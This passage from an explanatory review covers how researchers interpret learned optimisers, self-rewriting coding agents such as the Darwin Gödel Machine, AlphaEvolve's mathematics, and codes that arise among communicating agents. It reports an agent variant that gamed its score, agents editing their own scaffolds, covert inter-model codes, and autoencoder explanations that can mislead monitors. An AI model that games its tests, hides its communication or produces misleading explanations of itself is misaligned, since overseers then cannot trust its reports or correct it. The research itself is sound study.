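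This calculation is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why Lion trains networks well. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. In one comparison, a network trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images. This result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. On some large collections of text and images, Lion's advantage was not statistically significant.

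*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also arrived at sign-based updates, and treats this as independent support for them. The resulting optimiser also dropped a correction that Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, makes early in training, and began with small learning rates instead. The paper suggests that the small rates serve a similar purpose to the correction. This is plausible, but it is the paper's interpretation, because the search produced an optimiser and no explanation.

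Researchers had noticed before Lion that code can be readable but hard to understand. In a 2020 MIT News article about machine-generated curiosity algorithms, Martin Schneider of MIT said that people could read the code, but to understand it his team had to reason through every variable and operation and how they changed over time.

### Reverse engineering learned optimisers

Optimisers can also be neural networks. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained them on four kinds of problem, from fitting straight-line relationships to recognising handwritten digits. Each optimiser received only gradients. Each did better on the kind of problem it was trained on than three standard optimisers that the team had carefully tuned.

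To see what an optimiser was doing at a given moment, the team plotted the change it would make to a weight for every possible gradient. Familiar techniques have recognisable plots:

- Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate.
- Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends.
- Momentum moves the whole line up or down.
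- Adaptive methods, which change the learning rate in response to past gradients, change its slope.

The learned optimisers showed all of these patterns. The team also studied how the optimisers' internal states changed, using the same mathematics of attractors that Beer had applied to his circle catcher. Close to an attractor, the equations of an optimiser with many internal units reduced to ordinary momentum, in which each update is a fraction of the last one plus a multiple of the gradient. Two of the optimisers also changed their learning rate on a built-in schedule, even when they received no gradients.

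One mechanism was new. The network had a different attractor for each constant gradient, and together these attractors formed an S-shaped curve. Large gradients drew the network's state towards the ends of the curve, where the plotted line was less steep, so the optimiser took smaller steps. Existing adaptive methods achieve a similar effect by tracking the size of past gradients.

In the digit task, the optimiser also used different learning rates for different layers of the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warned that this was only a correlation, and that the optimiser might be responding to something else that differed between layers. They did not fully understand how the mechanisms worked together.

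Learned optimisers then became larger and harder to analyse. *VeLO* (2022) presents one trained on a wide range of networks and describes such optimisers as "often even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones. An evolutionary method set VeLO's weights, according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023). When its developers varied the planned length of training, VeLO sharply reduced the error just before the end each time. The developers had reason to look for this behaviour. People often lower the learning rate near the end of training, so the developers had given VeLO information about how much of the training was complete.

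Other researchers try to turn a learned rule into code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) records a black-box rule's outputs for many inputs, then evolves a formula that reproduces them. The formulas that copied the black box most accurately consistently trained agents better than those chosen to balance accuracy and simplicity, so making a rule easier to read made it less effective. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) skips the black box and uses language models to write candidate rules as code.

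### Known mechanisms and new ones

Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked of learned optimisers, "If they did learn a new optimization technique, how would we know?" An investigator needs to know what momentum looks like to recognise it, and wouldn't know what to look for in a technique that nobody has thought of. The four kinds of plot were a good way to find four familiar techniques, but a technique that depended on the order of the last hundred gradients might not stand out in any single plot.

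Evolved code has the same problem in a milder form. Google Research's *AutoML-Zero* evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and the search reinvented gradient descent even though those operations did not include the gradient. Researchers could recognize it at once because they already knew it. An equally useful operation with no name might have looked like another odd line of code. With Lion, the team could at least delete an odd line, such as the arcsine, and measure whether anything got worse.

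The labels for DiscoRL's predictions also came from familiar ideas. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely measure rewards and entropy, so these were natural things to look for. The tests can miss properties that researchers did not think to look for, as can the concepts that Hintze and colleagues chose in advance for their evolved agents.

One way to look for anything the familiar names don't cover is to build a system from only the named mechanisms and compare its performance with the original's. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that some of their learned optimisers had learned the same momentum as the best hand-tuned version and performed exactly as well, so momentum fully accounted for their performance. Their best optimisers did better than tuned momentum, so momentum alone can't explain them. The researchers suggested building a simpler optimiser from the mechanisms they had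 found. Any shortfall in its performance would show how much they had overlooked. A similar test for DiscoRL would replace the unnamed predictions with explicit forecasts of large rewards and policy entropy, then check whether agents still learned as well.

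## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model with a program around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and controls how many attempts it makes at a task. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold. In 2025, researchers used this ability to build an evolutionary search in which each agent writes the next one. The scaffold's code is the genome, so anyone can read what changed at each step, often with comments in plain English. The code accounts for only part of what these agents do, so they are harder to explain than their readable code might suggest.

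### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system makes the change, then measures how many programming tasks the new agent can solve.

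The first agent had two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files. Each round of the search had four steps.

1. **Choose a parent.** The search picks agents at random, with odds proportional to w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code.
2. **Propose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make it.
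3. **Test the child.** On the benchmark SWE-bench, each child tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents try another 140.
4. **Archive it.** The search keeps every child that can still edit code, however low its score. About half of the children on SWE-bench passed this test.

The formula favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

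SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

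Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not luck. Both the archive and the agents' growing skill at editing seem to have helped. But scores on the tasks used to select the best Polyglot agent overstated the gain. That agent scored 38.0 per cent on those tasks and 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

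### Six changes on the winning line

Like Avida, the system records every parent and child. The team could therefore trace the line from the first agent to the best one on SWE-bench and print the code that changed at each step. There were six changes:

1. Reject a solution that is empty or alters only test files, and try again.
2. Let the editor show a chosen range of lines.
3. Let the editor replace one exact piece of text, instead of overwriting the whole file.
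4. Summarise the earlier conversation when it gets too long for the model.
5. Produce up to three solutions, test each one and pick the best.
6. Show the model its earlier attempts and their test results before it tries again.

At two points on this line, an agent scored lower than its parent but had better descendants. Many later agents in the archive descend from node 24, the agent that made the third change. The team compares node 24 with node 6, whose change was also meant to make editing more precise, to show that details matter. Node 6 kept the old editing command and added options for changing particular lines or words. It scored 23.3 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for node 24.

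This comparison is less informative than it looks because node 24 had already inherited the ability to view a range of lines, while node 6 started from the original editor. Node 6's score also comes from 60 tasks, and node 24's from 200. The paper prints each agent's proposal next to the other's code, probably because somebody swapped the labels, so the stated reasons are uncertain too.

The tree shows which change came just before a rise in the score, but not how much that change contributes to the final agent, since model outputs vary from run to run and some changes may help only in combination. Knockouts could measure this. Six changes give 64 combinations, and testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing every combination would cost about $22,400, roughly as much as the original search. Some changes build on others, so there would be fewer combinations to test and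 the total would be lower. Zhang and colleagues' comparison runs disabled parts of the search instead, so they are better evidence about why the search succeeded than about how the resulting agent works.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

The changes might have suited only one model or one set of tasks. There was a particular reason to check this, because the model that proposed changes could see the private tests for the failed task. The team read the logs and code changes and found no memorised answers. They also moved the finished agents to new conditions, without further evolution:

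| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
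| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

An agent that evolved only on Python tasks also did about as well in other programming languages as one that had evolved on all of them, which is good evidence that the gains didn't come from memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models too, but the last two rows hardly support this. A gain of just over one point on Polyglot is about three tasks out of 225. The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred much better.

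### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Its system instead judges an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 6 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 18 of 30. The totals are 12 of 40 for A and 22 of 40 for B, so the system will usually choose B as a parent. The paper reports better results than earlier self-improving agents, using less computing time. With GPT-5, its agent matched the best officially checked human-engineered agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

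*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at one task. This system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to distinguish a general weakness from a one-off mistake. Or it can show the agent another agent's attempt at the same task. Thompson's colleagues had similarly recommended comparing an evolved circuit with its relatives.

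The search produced only 24 new agents, all running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The score on about 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between agents, the score fell to 74.6 per cent, only about two tasks below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repeats, so only the large differences here are meaningful.

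The two systems also differed in how well their improvements transferred to other tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither had evolved on, the Mendel agent scored 26.7 per cent, the first agent 16.7 per cent and the Huxley agent 13.3 per cent. The Huxley agent's improvements on Polyglot therefore did not help on SWE-bench Pro and may have done slight harm. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Mendel agent solved 96.9 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark.

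In all these systems, people wrote the procedure that decides how agents change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents edit that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track performance, and these improvements carried over to new kinds of task. Letting agents edit the procedure makes the record harder to interpret, because a child may do better if it inherited a better solver or if its parent had a better way of making changes.

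Family trees are also becoming less complete. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which parents pool their code changes and test results before producing children. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent can adopt a method from another branch, but the tree records only the edited agent as the child's parent. An idea may therefore have come from outside the recorded line, as with the "spurious ancestors" of self-copying programs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. To explain one of its solutions, an investigator would need the code as it stood when the agent produced that solution.

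### What readable code leaves unexplained

Readable code changes do help. In a separate experiment, one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score without doing what its makers intended, and the record of its code changes revealed this.

However, the language model that runs the code remains opaque. The same six changes added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 points with o3-mini, and nothing in the code explains the difference. The code shows exactly when the scaffold has the model summarize the conversation, but not why the model keeps one detail and drops another.

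Comments can also be wrong. According to a comment in the code for the fourth change, the summary function "keeps tool results as is for accuracy". The function actually keeps only the last two messages unchanged and replaces everything earlier, including any tool results, with a summary. Similarly, the first change is supposed to reject solutions that alter only test files, but it identifies those files by checking whether their paths begin with "tests/" or "test_" or end with "_test.py". A solution that altered only "astropy/table/tests/test_table.py", a test file in one of the SWE-bench projects, would therefore pass. Someone who relied on the comments would misdescribe both functions and wouldn't discover the mistake from the agent's score.

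Even when a program's comments describe its code accurately, a reader may credit the wrong part of the code for its score. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in the searches they studied into nine types. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common, but changes to a program's structure were more likely than average to raise the score. About two-thirds of edits were of more than one type, so a reader often can't tell whether a new structure or a new constant produced the gain. The team also took programs from partway through mathematical searches and tuned only their constants. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the search's final winner. In one of these, the search had reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886.

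Many details of a winning program are also accidental. Pelleriti and colleagues revisited 36 cases where a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new ones typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. An explanation should therefore cover what the successful versions have in common, which requires comparing several of them.

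Finally, these systems produce too much code for a person to read. The changes behind one Darwin Gödel Machine agent fill about 14 pages of the paper, and Pelleriti and colleagues' collection contains 10,672 different programs. A person can read the steps from the starting program to the winner, since the median is six for mathematical problems and four for coding contests, but would have to read the rest to learn why other branches failed. The team had a language model label the edits, and on a sample of 200 it chose exactly the same labels as a person 74.5 per cent of the time. The labels are useful for counting types of edit, but too unreliable for explaining any particular one.

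### What mathematicians learned from AlphaEvolve

Mathematicians often want evolved programs to give them a general idea as well as a good answer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. What they asked it to evolve largely determined whether anyone learned something general.

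In search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. Programs that search broadly tend to succeed early, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to succeed later. The final object may come from a chain of these programs, which are hard to interpret, but the object itself can still be studied. One such object, found for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao.

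In generalizer mode, one program has to solve the problem at every size, and its score is an average over many sizes. This worked well for Kakeya sets. Imagine a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves one side re-enters on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most:

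p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this is 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53 of the 125 points. The result slightly improved the best known bound. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, worked out formulas and proofs for such constructions, and in one case another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a central subject in number theory. This explained why the size of the set did not follow a simple polynomial. The program only had to build small sets, so the explanation came from analysing the program afterwards. The construction was also close to one in an existing paper, which the mathematicians had not given AlphaEvolve.

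For a related problem, Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians used it as a starting point, replacing the surfaces with simpler ones and adding ideas from probability. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known.

Georgiev and colleagues also influenced what the search found. In one two-dimensional case, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the known result until they told it what size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched that size in several ways. They got better general programs by showing AlphaEvolve solutions only for small cases. They usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would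 lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evolved program may therefore contain ideas that its users supplied, and an investigator needs the prompts and scoring rules to identify them.

AI systems now also contribute to mathematics without evolving programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists several examples. Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a long-standing problem about routes through a network, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced several papers with minimal human intervention. A mathematician can look for the general idea in a paper's argument, but an evolved program may come without an argument to examine.

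## Codes and conventions invented by groups of agents

So far, the thing to explain has been inside a single circuit, network or program. When agents communicate, they can develop a code or habit that belongs to the group. An investigator can record every message and still not know what any of them mean, because nobody has written down their definitions.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic situation in 1969 as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players gain if the action suits the state. Suppose the weather is either rain or sun, the signals are A and B, and the receiver must bring an umbrella or a hat. The players can succeed every time by using A for rain and B for sun, or the reverse. Nothing about the signals favours either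 code, so the one they end up with is a convention. They can also get stuck with the sender always using the same signal and the receiver ignoring it.

Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, can find a code by trial and error. At first the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver guesses. Whenever a guess is right, training makes both networks' choices slightly more likely. If the sender uses A a little more often in rain, a receiver that responds to A with an umbrella succeeds a little more often, and training strengthens that response. The sender is then more likely to succeed when it uses A in rain, so training strengthens that choice too.

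In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two networks played a game with images. Both saw the same pair of images, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and the receiver had to pick the target. The networks learned to do this. An observer might assume that their symbols stood for the things in the pictures.

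### Communicating about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested that assumption using photographs of 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets, and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. Each pair of photographs showed two different concepts. An existing image-recognition network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, which the agents received as input.

In one version of the game, the sender and receiver saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, so if the sender's target was a beaver, the receiver had to pick out a photograph of another beaver. Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced this version to encourage agents to communicate about concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni ran each version from 100 random starting points, and the agents learned to communicate in 96 runs with the same photographs and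 in 19 with different ones.

To find out how the agents represented the photographs, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of photographs was inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the original input, then correlated these sets of similarities. In the successful same-photograph runs, the sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's, but each agent's had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input's.

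Photographs of the same concept became less alike inside the sender. This counts against one possible explanation, that the agents had stopped distinguishing one beaver from another because the game never required it, since that should have made the photographs more alike. On a scale where 1 means the same, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

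Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table shows how often the receiver picked the target, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs, which suggests that the agents were comparing the two images. A simple code of this kind would use A for "the target is the brighter one" and B for "the target is the darker one". It would work on images of beavers, bayonets or noise, and the agents would not need a concept of any of these things. The agents' actual comparison was more obscure, and Bouchacourt and Baroni could not identify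 it.

The noise test shows that success isn't evidence that agents communicate about concepts. Their symbols may still carry information about concepts when the agents look at photographs. Agents trained on different photographs succeeded 83 per cent of the time, so their code must have depended on something that photographs of the same concept tend to share, though this could be as simple as a typical colour or texture.

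*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that it should not be very surprising that agents can win communication games without meaningful messages, because they can turn low-level image details, perhaps even pixels, into an arbitrary code. The paper explores what would push agents towards more meaningful messages in a harder game, where the receiver must find the target among 128 images.

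### Topographic similarity

If messages have several symbols, investigators can check whether similar objects get similar messages. They usually measure this with topographic similarity, for which later researchers often cite Brighton and Kirby's *Understanding Linguistic Evolution* (2006). *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes how to calculate it. For every pair of objects, investigators count the features in which the two differ and the edits needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of counts, which compares their rankings.

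Here are three possible codes for four objects:

| Object | Ordered code | Scrambled code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD | DA |
| Blue circle | BC | AD | BC |
| Blue square | BD | BC | BD |

In the ordered code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The free-order code uses the same symbols with the same meanings, but reverses their order for the red square. The four objects form six pairs:

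| Pair | Features that differ | Edits, ordered | Edits, scrambled | Edits, free order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation uses each count's rank within its column. In the features column, the four 1s share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the two 2s share ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so each 1 has a deviation of −1 and each 2 has a deviation of 2. The scrambled column has the same deviations, but its 2s are in different rows. Multiplying the two columns' deviations row by row and adding the products gives −2 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −6. Two identical columns would give 12, so the correlation for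 the scrambled code is −6/12 = −0.5. It is 1 for the ordered code and 0.5 for the free-order code.

The free-order code loses half its score even though every symbol keeps its meaning. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) warns that both free word order and synonyms can lower the score of a code built from reusable parts. A high score can also occur by chance when there are few objects. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects, eight score 1, so a random assignment has a one in three chance of looking perfectly organised. Shuffling the messages many times and recalculating the score each time would provide a control.

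A code can also work well despite low topographic similarity. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) tested whether agents could communicate about feature combinations they had not encountered in training. Among codes that let them do so with more than 98 per cent accuracy, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

Researchers still use topographic similarity, but they now also use methods that look for the parts of a code. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) extracts units resembling words or parts of words and lists what each one means. It found no obvious correlation between topographic similarity and the number of meanings per unit. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) searches automatically for patterns that link messages to features of the images.

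### Messages that make no difference

All these methods compare messages with what the sender saw, and none tests whether the receiver uses the messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish "positive signaling", in which an agent's messages are linked to its own observations or actions, from "positive listening", in which the messages affect another agent's behaviour. They found that positive signaling can occur without positive listening.

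In one experiment, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs each round, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. After training, an agent's message carried information about its next action. With two possible actions, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. An observer would probably conclude that the agents were announcing their plans.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The agents' own messages could no longer affect anything, yet the mutual information was almost the same, 0.198, because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Training made those layers sort situations by the best action, so the messages differed by action too. When separate networks chose the messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

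Lowe and colleagues measured listening directly by changing only the message and calculating how much the receiving agent's action probabilities changed. The message made practically no difference in 89 per cent of test games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The agents didn't need it, because they could predict each other's actions nearly as well from the payoffs alone.

Switching off the messages of trained agents is a less reliable test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input. Performance may therefore drop even if the messages contained nothing useful.

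In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, by contrast, the receiver could identify the target only from the messages, so success showed that it used them but didn't show what they meant.

### Signalling games in 2026

Many earlier experiments used only two agents, or agents that could only send or only receive. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations in which every agent does both. After a successful exchange, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same symbol in a similar scene. The listener learns which object the speaker meant and learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. No agent can access another's internal states. Toquebiau and colleagues measured how conventional a code was by the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. More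 conventional codes were easier to learn, which should help them spread.

Other researchers now use language models as players. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a sender and a receiver build codes from arbitrary tokens using different kinds of memory. The sender has instructions to reuse the same code for the same type of object, so the agents do not invent the code's structure entirely on their own. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that similar models could independently develop covert codes. These codes were hard for outside observers to interpret, though models often understood them better than people did.

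A code that looks like English can also be misleading. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of networks used to study a language model. One writes an English explanation of the model's internal state at a given moment, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from that text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats this as a signalling game and proves that good reconstruction cannot show that the explanations are true. Suppose the first network swaps the words "cat" and "dog" everywhere and the second swaps them back. Reconstruction is as good as before, but the explanations misinform anyone who reads them.

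Denamganaï also tested two real autoencoders. A language model read the autoencoders' explanations and had to pick the true account of a conversation from among altered versions. On a scale where 0 is its score with mismatched explanations and 100 is perfect, it scored 12 for one autoencoder and about 25 for the other. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored 92 to 100. One of the autoencoders had developed a partly private code, but this didn't account for the low scores. As in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment, the networks had learned only what their game required, which didn't include producing explanations that rule out false accounts.

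### A naming game among language models

A convention can be much simpler than a code. In the naming game, agents only have to agree on a name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The standard group had 24 agents, and all the agents in a group used the same model.

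At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so no agent has any reason to aim for agreement across the group.

Groups agreed on a single letter with all four models tested, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The models' weights never changed, so everything a group had learned was in its members' records of recent games.

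With the whole alphabet available, groups always settled on A, which single agents also strongly preferred. To look for a bias that single agents did not have, Flint Ashery and colleagues offered only the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each letter about half of the time, and no model's first choices differed significantly from an even split. Most groups still favoured M:

| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
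|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The result for Claude is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

### Why a test of one agent missed the bias

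The bias of Llama 3.1 first appeared at an agent's third choice. An agent that had failed twice, switching each time to the letter its last partner used, chose M next 85 per cent of the time if its latest partner had chosen M, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time if that partner had chosen Q. The two histories differ only in that the letters are swapped, so an unbiased agent would have followed its partner equally often in both. This bias made M slightly more common, which gave agents more successes with M to remember, until the whole group used it.

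So the bias is in the individual agent, but only in how it responds to certain memories. An agent with an empty memory shows no sign of it. Testing an agent with one remembered game would have been misleading, because Llama 3.1 agents chose M only 48.7 per cent of the time at that stage. To predict what a group will do, an investigator needs to know how an agent responds to every possible memory and which memories the agents will give one another.

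In a follow-up by the same team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted each model's probability of choosing either of two words for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again, and checked that the simulations closely matched groups of real models.

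In the simulations, interaction could strengthen or reverse the preferences of individual agents, or create new ones. For instance, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two models' groups on "his".

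Group size also affected which word a group chose. In small groups, a few lucky early matches could decide the outcome. In larger groups luck averaged out, and above a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that whether such an agreement counts as a norm can therefore depend on the size of the group. It is hard to call a choice a convention in Lewis's sense if the group could never have settled on the alternative.

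### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to a convention. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other. The last two columns of the table show how many were needed to convert the rest. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The models' thresholds ranged from zero to 67 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began by agreeing on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

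These numbers depend partly on the cutoff, since for most models only conversions within 30 rounds counted. But the large differences between overturning M and overturning Q fit the bias found earlier. Adding one committed agent may be enough to overturn an agreement that looks stable in daily use, and the agents' matching answers would not show this vulnerability.

Newer models vary as much. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models' groups changed their convention when 20 per cent of agents were committed, and five needed 30 per cent or more. Another two models' groups kept their convention at every proportion tested, and the remaining two never formed one. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models in one group and found that the stronger model's preferred name took over. The paper attributes this to larger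 models sticking more firmly to whatever is most common in their memories.

Agents outside the laboratory also develop naming habits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that AI agents had made up for themselves on a wiki. The names contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Open", "Research" and "Scout", of which only 256 were distinct. A simple model produced 252 distinct pieces and a similar spread of popularity by inventing a new piece 7 per cent of the time and otherwise copying an earlier one at random. Meaning and prestige are therefore not needed to explain the agents' choices, though the model's good fit doesn't prove that neither played a part.

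### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that language models have probably read about experiments like the naming game, so agents that agree may be repeating what they know usually happens. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would eventually agree.

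In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. If agents had then followed the advice to repeat their first success forever, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent that knows the game also has no reason to prefer M to Q, or to abandon an agreement when a few agents hold out against it.

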